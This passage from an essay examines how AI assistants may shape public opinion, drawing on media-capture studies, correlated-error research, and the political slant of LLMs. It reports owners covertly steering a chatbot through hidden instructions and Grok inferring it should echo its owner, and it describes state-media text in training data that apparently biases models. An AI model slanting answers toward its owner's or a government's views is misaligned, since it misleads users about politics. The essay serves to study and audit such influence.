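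As in the earlier example with one elite, suppose that enacting the preferred policy is worth 1 and that moving opinion by x costs kx². When k is 25, an elite will move opinion by at most 20 percentage points. A policy with 70% support is then safe, because a rival would gain nothing by bringing support down to 50%. When k is 4, an elite will move opinion by up to 50 points, so only unanimous support is safe.

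This gives the elite in power a reason to raise support for a policy that already has a majority. Suppose k is 25 and 60% of the public supports the policy the elite wants. The elite can enact it without spending anything, but when the rival takes over, the rival can spend 0.25 to lower support to 50% and enact the opposite policy. If the first elite spends 0.25 to raise support to 70%, its policy will survive the change of government. If there is a 90% chance that the first elite will still want this policy in the next period, the investment returns about 0.9 on average, or a little less if that elite values future gains below present ones.

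Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks". The lock is only partial because circumstances may change, and in this example there is a 10% chance that the protected policy will turn out to be the one the rival wants.

Although the elites here are completely opposed, opinion doesn't return to where it started. The first elite moves it by 10 points and the second leaves it there because reversing the change would cost too much. The model exaggerates this problem by letting only the elite in power influence the public. In a real democracy the opposition can campaign at the same time, which would make a lock harder to establish. But the model may fairly describe influences that the government mostly controls, such as school curricula and public broadcasting.

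These locks become impossible once persuasion is cheap enough. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, both elites tend to keep the public close to evenly divided when persuasion is cheap, because each can then win a majority at little cost whenever it takes power. Polls in such a society would show support staying near 50%, as they would if the two sides' efforts had cancelled out, but every government would get the policy it wanted.

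## What happens when one persuader dominates?

Economists have studied several cases in which people heard mostly one side because a government controlled the broadcasters or blocked the alternatives. None involved AI, but they are probably the closest thing to a test of how well vigilance works without competing persuaders.

### One independent television channel in Russia

In Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, state television backed Unity, a party the government's allies had founded a few months earlier. NTV, the only national channel independent of the government, was friendlier to the opposition. Its signal reached about three quarters of the population, and which places received it had little to do with local politics. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) compared voting in places that could receive NTV with voting in similar places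 that could not.

In the 2011 published version, access to NTV lowered Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. These effects are very large, given that Unity won only about 23% of the vote nationally.

Viewers who had only the state channels could presumably guess that these favoured the government. If they had fully allowed for this, they should have been harder to win over, and a second channel should have made less difference. But viewers who know a channel is biased still don't know what it has left out. Unity was also so new that few people can have had a settled opinion of it.

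NTV was a rival persuader with its own political interests, so the result doesn't show that its viewers voted more wisely. The 2009 version also found that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news. That would fit the idea that competition protects people, but the 2011 article reports the finding about other sources only in a footnote about one measure.

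### German radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

German radio carried almost no politics until 1929. The Weimar government then introduced political news that favoured it, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and within weeks the same stations were campaigning for the Nazis.

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these two changes to measure radio's effect. They calculated signal strength in each district from the transmitters' position and power, then compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception. As a check, they looked at elections before radio carried political news and found that signal strength generally didn't predict the results.

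| Election | Whom radio favoured | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The 2.9-point difference in 1933 is about a quarter of the Nazis' gain between November 1932 and March 1933, and by then they had controlled radio for only five weeks. Adena and colleagues also estimate that radio persuaded 58% of the people who joined the party in the party's first two months on the air.

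Most listeners did not change their behaviour because of the broadcasts. The researchers calculate that the persuasion rate, the share of the audience who did, was about 37% for the message against extremist parties in 1930 and about 10% for the message to vote Nazi in 1933. For comparison, they cite 65% for NTV's message against the governing party in Russia. The rates differ partly because it is easier to put people off a party than to win their votes for another. The Nazi campaign was also short, and was aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

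By the later 1930s, the Nazi regime had closed all independent newspapers and was broadcasting intense propaganda against Jews. Adena and colleagues measured the propaganda's effect by how many Jews the authorities deported from each city, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and by how many antisemitic letters residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In an average city, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger increased deportations by 21% and letters by 22%.

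The effect of radio varied between cities. Some German cities had massacred their Jewish residents during the Black Death, around 1349, and historians have found that these cities remained more antisemitic centuries later. There, the effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities where Jews had lived in 1349 without a massacre, a stronger signal *reduced* deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false concluded that the regime was worse than they had thought, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

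This is good evidence that people can resist a persuader who has no rival, although a massacre almost six centuries earlier is a rough measure of what people believed in 1937. It supports Mercier's view that propaganda works mainly on people who already half agree with it. But it also shows that vigilance protects existing beliefs, including prejudices. Listeners compare a message with what they already believe, and where they were already prejudiced, this made the propaganda more convincing.

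Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech helped German radio protect democracy before 1933. That seems right, but the central control that had kept the Nazis off the radio also made it easy for them to take over the radio.

### Free access to uncensored news in Beijing

A monopoly on information can survive even when people can get around it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) studied 1,800 university students in Beijing. Some received 18 months of free access to software that bypasses China's internet censorship, and the researchers could see which foreign websites they visited.

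Nearly half of these students never used the software, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites. Another group received the software and four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash prizes. These students went from almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a research centre at Stanford. American subscribers spend about 13 minutes a week on the newspaper's site.

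The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those new to uncensored news paid to keep their access. The students also became more pessimistic about China's economy, reported 21% less trust in its government, and were more likely to plan to study abroad.

Fear of punishment doesn't explain why the first group stayed away, because the same fear would have kept the second group from continuing. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. The students had some idea that the domestic media were censored but could not fully correct for it. Vigilance helps people judge the messages they receive, but it is much less help in noticing that an important message never arrived or that it would be worth looking for.

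The news also did not spread far by word of mouth. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. In the researchers' simulations, censorship would remain effective even if many more students had free access, but giving every student both access and encouragement would eventually inform the whole student population.

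### Why more outlets are harder to silence

In 2001, the state-controlled company Gazprom took over the television channel NTV. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) use a simple model to show why several independent channels would be much more expensive for a government to take over than one. They use the term "media capture" for a government getting the media to suppress bad news in exchange for money or favours.

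In the model, n outlets may discover proof that the government is bad. Those that report it equally share an audience worth a in total. The government can pay an outlet to keep quiet, but each unit of benefit to the outlet costs the government τ units, because bribes are illegal and favours are inefficient. Staying in power is worth r to the government.

If every other outlet has agreed to keep quiet, the last one would have the story to itself and could earn the whole of a. The government must therefore pay each outlet as though it were a monopoly. Silencing all of them costs nτa, so the media stay free when

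n > r / (τa).

For example, if a is 10, τ is 2 and r is 90, silencing each outlet costs 20. The government can afford to silence four outlets for 80, but not five for 100. Adding a fifth outlet therefore protects the public even though the audience is no bigger. If all five reported the news, each would earn only 2, a tenth of what the government would have to pay for its silence.

Independence also depends on τ. Besley and Prat expect a state-owned outlet to be the easiest to influence, unless it has protections like the BBC's, and widely held private media to be the hardest. An owner with other businesses is easier to reward. They give the example of Fiat, a carmaker that once controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers and could gain from import restrictions or new roads. Many AI companies are in a similar position, because they or their parent companies want government contracts,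 permits for data centres or favourable rules on chips.

Several assumptions make the result more optimistic than it might otherwise be. Outlets in the model can hide news but can't invent it, and they all have the same information. Most importantly for AI, every voter learns the news as soon as a single outlet reports it.

Suppose the outlets in the example are five AI assistants, each with a fifth of the users, and nobody consults more than one. An assistant that reports the bad news now earns only 2, from its own users, whatever the others do. The government can silence it for 4, and all five for 20. With fifty assistants, the total would still be 20. Adding providers no longer makes silence more expensive, because no provider can win over another's users by telling them the truth.

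### Many providers, but one assistant

The market for AI assistants is concentrated, though less than it was. ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in June 2026, as more people chose Google's Gemini (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and PPC Land reported in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

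In the United States, 49% of adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to a Pew survey described in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Regular use is growing faster. The share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

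About 42% of chatbot users say they use chatbots to search for information, which would be roughly one American adult in five. Some users ask about politics. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters using AI to research their ballots before the midterms and to choose candidates. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

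None of these figures measures how many people rely on a single assistant, and good data on this are hard to find. A country can have ten competing assistants while most of its residents use only one each, and those residents would not see the other nine's answers. Caswell (2026), in *Reddit users aren't picking one AI chatbot anymore*, describes enthusiasts who use several assistants, but for different tasks. Someone who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about elections still consults only one assistant about elections.

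Ordinary users may be less willing to try different systems. In *The Battle for AI Isn't About Models. It's About Habits*, Webster (2026) expects people to settle on one AI system, just as they came to do most of their shopping in one place. Many may not choose that system themselves. In *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, Webster (2026) reports that 86 million Americans use AI at work and most also use it at home, but that the ranking of the most popular systems changes completely when workers can choose for themselves.

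Relying on one assistant need not be dangerous if people choose it carefully and can leave. Collina and colleagues proved that a user can do well with a single system if she tests them all first and picks the best. They also cite a model by Gradwohl and colleagues in which competition can force persuaders to fully inform the listener, as long as each might share the listener's interests exactly. A self-interested provider then risks losing the listener if it holds anything back, because its rivals may not be self-interested.

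Making it easier to switch assistants would help in the same way. An assistant that remembers years of a person's conversations, documents and preferences is tiresome to replace, so its maker can slant its answers further before the person leaves. Rules that let users take this history to a rival would reduce the maker's advantage.

But the Beijing experiment suggests that switching rights might not be enough. The students could read foreign news for free whenever they liked, but most never tried. People who are satisfied with their assistant may likewise see no reason to compare it with another. Prompting them to compare might do more, for example with a button that sends a political question to a rival company's system and shows both answers.

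Ghosh and colleagues propose a similar-looking interface that presents several "personas" with different views side by side. They hope this would expose users to more perspectives and make them think harder. It might, but the personas would typically run on the same underlying model, so the company that made the model would still decide which perspectives appeared and how well each was argued.

Many countries already limit the concentration of ownership in traditional media. German law presumes that a broadcaster has too much power over opinion once its channels reach 30% of television viewing. A similar threshold would have covered ChatGPT while it had more than half the market. But a cap on market share does little for people who use only one assistant. If four companies each had a quarter of the users, all four would be below the German threshold, even if no user ever heard from more than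 one of them.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, measures plurality better by considering how many sources each person uses as well as how many are available. Regulators could do the same for AI by surveying how often people check one assistant's political answers against another source.

### When owners steer a chatbot

A company can slant its own AI product without being bribed. It can train the model on chosen examples, add hidden instructions to every conversation, or block certain questions. Changing the instructions takes minutes and can affect every user at once.

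The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that it had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, which the company blamed on another unauthorised change.

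Musk has also asked for changes openly. In July 2025, he apologised for Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation and promised to fix it. According to *The New York Times*, the next day's version gave low fertility rates as the answer instead. The newspaper put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that updates that summer had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third. Even an owner who wants to change a model's politics may therefore have trouble doing it precisely.

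Governments can steer chatbots too. The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, in line with Chinese censorship rules. The cause is less clear in a study cited by Ghosh and colleagues, in which Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian that it answered in English. It could be political pressure, caution about a sensitive subject or a badly designed filter. Whatever the cause, a Russian speaker with no other source is worse off.

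We don't know how much such steering changes people's views. Kalla's covert chatbot barely moved attitudes in eight weeks, but it could try to persuade people only when the subject came up. A voter who asks an assistant whom to vote for has raised the subject herself and wants to hear the answer, so she is more like the participants in Kalla's open conversation.

The Grok cases came to light because the changes were crude. Users notice when a chatbot brings up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, but not when it mentions a candidate's strengths slightly more often than her rival's. Someone who uses only one assistant has nothing to compare it with, so outside researchers who question many systems are more likely to find a subtle slant.

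Disclosing a chatbot's instructions makes it easier for outsiders to scrutinize. After the incident in May, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, outsiders could point to a newly added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Disclosure might also help users directly, since people were harder to persuade when they had already seen a chatbot's instructions to persuade them.

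But published instructions reveal only part of what determines an answer. Later in July, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Palestine. The programmer Simon Willison examined its instructions and found nothing that told it to do so. xAI said the model had inferred from its identity that it should find out what xAI or Musk thought. The company then added an instruction to stop this. The published instructions alone would not have revealed the behaviour, so disclosure needs to come with independent tests of the answers.

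### Could a personal assistant screen out manipulation?

One proposed defence is to give everyone an AI assistant that checks advertisements, campaign texts, product reviews and other persuasive messages before its user sees them. The assistant could block manipulative messages or attach a warning.

Such an assistant could supply much of the information that vigilant people usually lack. In the earlier example, a buyer who couldn't tell whether a reviewer was honest or paid raised her belief that a product was good from 0.5 to 0.61 after reading praise. An assistant that discovered the reviewer was paid would return her belief to 0.5, and one that confirmed the reviewer was honest would raise it to 0.82. The assistant wouldn't get tired of checking, and it might recognise that one seller had written fifty reviews under fifty names, which the buyer couldn't do alone.

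Some evidence suggests that this could work. When Costello and colleagues gave a second chatbot the transcript of a misleading conversation, its point-by-point rebuttal more than reversed the effect on people's beliefs. A personal assistant could see its user's private conversations with other chatbots and respond immediately.

The assistant decides what its user hears about everything else. For example, a voter might receive 50 messages a week from each of two parties, with each message moving her 0.1 points towards its sender, so that the messages cancel out. If her new assistant blocks 20 messages from the first party and 40 from the second, 30 and 10 remain. She would probably feel better protected because she sees far less political persuasion than before, but the remaining messages move her 2 points a week towards the first party.

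The imbalance may not reflect bias, since the second party may have sent twice as many manipulative messages. The voter can't tell, because she never sees the messages the filter blocks. She is like the students in Beijing in this way, except that she chose her filter and trusts it.

Other persuaders would also have a strong reason to target the assistant. A firm that once had to win over a million customers separately could instead try to pay the one company whose assistant screens messages for them, or write messages designed to convince the assistant. The AI judges that Suttle and Lillis tested varied enormously in how well they withstood a one-sided argument. An assistant that is easily persuaded might be worse than none if people became less careful about the messages it approved.

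Some of these problems have partial solutions. The assistant could label messages instead of hiding them, so that users could still read the ones it flagged. The company that provides it could earn money only from users, and the law could require that company to act in their interests, as it does for lawyers and some financial advisers. People could also use one company's assistant to screen messages and another's chatbot for advice, so that no company would be screening its own chatbot's advice.

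A second assistant could also audit the first. In the example, the screen blocks 60 messages a week, or 3,120 a year. A random 5% sample would contain 156 messages, about 52 from the first party and 104 from the second, which is far too lopsided to be chance. The auditor would then have to read the messages and judge whether the second party's were more manipulative. This check would be useful as long as the auditor didn't share the first assistant's slant.

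## What happens when rival AI systems push the same way?

A user who doubts one assistant's answer can put the same question to another company's assistant. This helps only if the second assistant would make different mistakes. If both have learned the same mistake or slant, their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right, though it will probably make her more confident in it.

### How many sources do five assistants amount to?

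The effective number of independent sources is how many truly independent sources would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. For n sources whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula gives the number of independent sources, m, whose average would have the same error variance as the average of n correlated sources. If each source's error has variance σ², the average of m independent sources has an error variance of σ²/m. The average of n sources whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

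Five assistants with a ρ of 0.75 therefore count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 1.25 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.33 here.

| Average correlation | Five sources count as | Ten sources count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

A ρ of 0.75 means that three quarters of the variance in each assistant's errors is common to all of them. Averaging shrinks only the remaining quarter, so adding providers won't do much to satisfy the convex hull condition unless their errors are fairly independent.

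The formula also misses any lean that is the same on every question, because correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together from one question to the next. If five assistants all favoured the governing party by 3 points on every question, and their errors were otherwise independent, the formula would count them as five sources even though their average would still be 3 points off.

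### How alike are their mistakes?

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses data on more than 350 LLMs. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, the models' mistakes matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On another set, with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

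Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a firm called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

This weakens the case for using one assistant to audit another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked as correct any wrong answer it would also have given.

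Large commercial models also make similar errors when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 past events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. These correlations hardly changed when questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training were removed. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while Spiro estimates 1.3. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, at which three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5.

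But some of the 0.77 correlation is unavoidable, because the same unforeseeable events surprise any two forecasters. If two people each give a coin about a 50% chance of landing heads, both will be too low when it lands heads and too high when it lands tails, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if they have never met. Because of these shared surprises, and because the human figures come from other research, the comparison probably exaggerates how much more alike the models are.

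Copies of a single model add little independent judgment. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) built small betting markets in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-agent market was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent working alone, and increasing the number of agents to forty did not improve accuracy.

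Mixing model families lowered the correlation to 0.40 across four small models from different developers, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A second opinion from a rival company's assistant is therefore more useful than asking the same assistant again, but usually much less useful than one from an independent person.

### From shared mistakes to shared influence

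These questions all have right answers, so correlated errors on them are only indirect evidence that AI systems push people's preferences in the same direction. Two assistants could both be wrong about the capital of Australia and still give a student opposite advice about what to do with her life.

Models that are similar in one way aren't reliably similar in another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended requests with their mistakes on ten sets of factual and reasoning questions. After adjustment for ability, pairs of models whose open-ended answers differed more in meaning were no less likely to make the same mistakes.

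Open-ended answers bear more directly on what people want, because they influence which options a person considers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

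Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. *Artificial Hivemind* used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and any two descriptions of a phone case will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still passed the original threshold for high similarity. The answers in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, which would show whether people are any more original.

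In their own test, 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI still compared time to a river in 80% of their metaphors about it. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and asking for variety reliably increased it, though users have to think to ask. A clichéd metaphor does no harm, but 15% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected from real users involved brainstorming. Consulting several assistants for ideas adds little if they all suggest the same few.

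The most direct evidence comes from *DeliberationBench*, an experiment that measured the effect on people. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of them discussed a policy topic and the rest discussed travel. The models were supposed to act as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade anyone, but 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

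The six models changed people's minds in similar ways. The differences between them were statistically significant on only one of 12 topics, emissions targets, and with 12 tests that one result could easily be chance. People did experience the models differently, finding DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rating GPT-5 lower on most of these counts. Someone could therefore try several assistants that feel quite different and come away from each with a similar change of mind.

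The experiment might have missed moderate differences between models, since only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Also, half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave, and many people have no settled view on that.

A shared push can also be beneficial. The 65 proposals in the experiment came from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. On average, conversations with the models moved opinion in the same direction as deliberation had. The models may push the same way partly because most people would reach those conclusions if they learned more. Unlike deliberation, however, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

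### Do the models share a political slant?

Rival AI systems mostly lean the same way on political questionnaires. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who agree with them. All 66 landed in a narrow region left of the centre of parliament. On a scale where 100 means identical answers, leading models from different families averaged 92 with one another, compared with 89 for politicians from the same party. Whether a model was Chinese or Western, or openly released or not, made no detectable difference. Barmettler calls this a "diversity illusion", in which many suppliers offer much the same politics.

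The results changed when Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Of the eight that answered often enough to compare, most now agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. The models also disagreed with each other far more. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Llama on 31, so they voted differently on at least 28.

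Grok rejected progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate, which looks more like a bias against change than a left or right leaning. Some models' votes also varied with the language of the question. Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

It's risky to infer from questionnaires alone that AI systems push the same way. The referendum test also has weaknesses, since it allowed only yes-or-no answers and the models may have seen some of the results in training. But a voter who asks for help with her ballot is asking something much closer to the referendum questions than to a questionnaire, and on those questions she might well get a different answer by switching assistants.

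Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, distinguish between the views a model expresses by default and the range it is willing to express. They had 27 models write essays on political propositions, first with no assigned role and then as people with extreme views. Most models were left-leaning and liberal by default, but when asked to argue for other positions, they covered anywhere from less than 1% to 67% of the range of possible views. These models are now old, but the distinction is still useful. People who accept an assistant's first answer are exposed mainly to the shared default, but if they ask for the other side's case, the help they get may differ greatly between companies.

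### Why do rival systems resemble one another?

Developers train their models on much the same text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) chose three open models whose training data did not overlap, and used other LLMs to classify samples of the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, the stances in the four datasets from the main stage of training had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Developers who collect their text separately still seem to get similar political content, probably because they all draw on the same web.

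The models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training data, averaging 0.88. This doesn't prove that the data caused the stances, because each correlation covers only eight issues and nobody tested whether changing the data would change the models. An LLM also did the classifying and might share the slant it was meant to detect, although its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on 200 documents.

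Another likely cause is preference training, a later stage in which developers adjust a model to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike. Different companies' raters plausibly like the same answers, which would make those companies' models converge too, but the comparison doesn't test this.

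Researchers disagree about which training stage matters more for models' political leanings. Barmettler suspects preference training, because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers in German despite presumably learning from different text. Ceron and colleagues found the same political direction in most models before any preference training. Both could be right if the first stage sets the direction and later stages strengthen it. In the one model family for which Ceron and colleagues had all the training data, the later stages contained less political text, but that text leaned further left.

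Developers may also train their models on answers from other companies' models, which can pass on habits and leanings without anyone intending it. The same could happen as AI-written text accumulates on the web. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the similarity they found, but companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to check. Shared commercial motives could also lead the systems to push the same way.

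### One government, several assistants

Shared data also lets an outside persuader influence several rival systems at once. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this might happen with Chinese state media. The researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training LLMs, for long passages that matched news articles the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia and 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would remove only a small part of the material.

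Commercial models appear to have learned from state media text. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, they completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese state-controlled news on the same topics had a smaller effect, which suggests that the scripted content mattered, not just the language or subject.

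Commercial models showed the expected pattern. Waight and colleagues report on a companion website that human raters who compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its country's main language where the press was less free. Both comparisons have other possible explanations. For example, people writing in Chinese might be more favourable to China even without state media. The training experiment makes the state-media explanation more convincing, but it used a small, old model.

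Speakers of smaller languages may be more exposed to rival systems that push the same way. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compiled 118 million state media articles and found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A Uyghur speaker who switches assistants would probably get much of the same material, so asking in a second language might help her more.

In Besley and Prat's model, the government has to pay each media outlet separately. But free articles on the web can enter every developer's training data, and publishing them costs the same whether there are two developers or twenty. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been mostly unintentional, but they point out that governments now have a reason to seek it.

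### How much agreement is too much?

Models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95% of those right, while the other half are hard and each gets 45% right. Then both models will be wrong on about 15% of all questions, with an error correlation of 0.3, even though the models are unconnected.

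In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the question sets from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which one of them had co-written. When they accounted for how hard each question was and how appealing each wrong answer was, the models' excess agreement shrank considerably and became slightly negative for some pairs.

Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent, because they have to estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will just look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity appeared only after other companies' models were added. For one of the two question sets, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were independent or the sample was too uniform to reveal their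 similarity. For the other, where the sample included many open models, they concluded that some excess similarity was real.

The choice of baseline matters a lot when deciding how to reduce shared errors. If hard questions cause the errors, training models on more varied data may not help. The baseline matters less to a person seeking a second opinion, because five assistants that give her the same wrong answer don't protect her, whatever the cause.

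Rival AI systems may also agree because they are right. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Shared bias could produce that result, but so could sound judgement, because every firm should reject a badly unsuited applicant.

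Better models can also leave users better off even if their remaining errors are more alike. Someone who takes the majority answer of five independent assistants, each wrong 20% of the time, will be wrong about 6% of the time. One assistant that is wrong 5% of the time does slightly better, and the majority answer of five identical copies is also wrong 5% of the time. This argument works for questions of fact, but where people disagree about values, there may be no correct answer to explain why the assistants agree.

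### Do shared errors reach people?

Similar systems can distort public opinion only if people adopt what they say. The second part of Spiro's study tested this with 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's combined human forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but they were also moving towards the eventual outcome, as forecasts should when news comes in. After allowing for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models.

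The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The second human forecast came from early 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and the models that made the predictions did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer. A person with no view on a question might respond very differently.

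The last part of the study suggests that the models learned many of their errors from people. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters overestimated the same kinds of events as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. The resemblance disappeared afterwards, but five areas are far too few to explain why. If the models mostly repeat existing human biases, together they may strengthen people's opinions more than they change them. An experiment that measures only changes of mind could easily miss this effect.

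### What would an audit of diversity measure?

To find out whether users can get a truly different view from rival AI systems, an audit should measure how the systems affect people's preferences. The number of companies and their market shares are weak evidence either way. Comparing the wording of answers isn't enough either, since models with very different styles influenced people in similar ways in DeliberationBench.

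Researchers could randomly assign people to one of several assistants or to no assistant, then ask them what they want and observe what they choose. Suppose three assistants raise support for a policy by 3, 4 and 5 points compared with the group that had no assistant. Their shared push is the average, 4 points, and their individual effects differ from it by −1, 0 and +1, so a person who consults all three still moves by about 4 points. If the effects were instead +5, −4 and −1, the shared push would be zero and consulting all three would protect her well. The group with no assistant is essential because a study that only compared the assistants with one another would miss the shared push in the first case.

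The questions should cover both concrete choices and general principles, in all the languages people use, because Barmettler's results changed with the kind of question and the language. Human answers to the same questions would show how much variety to expect. Jo and colleagues also recommend choosing a varied set of models, trying several reasonable baselines and investigating any conclusion that depends on only one baseline.

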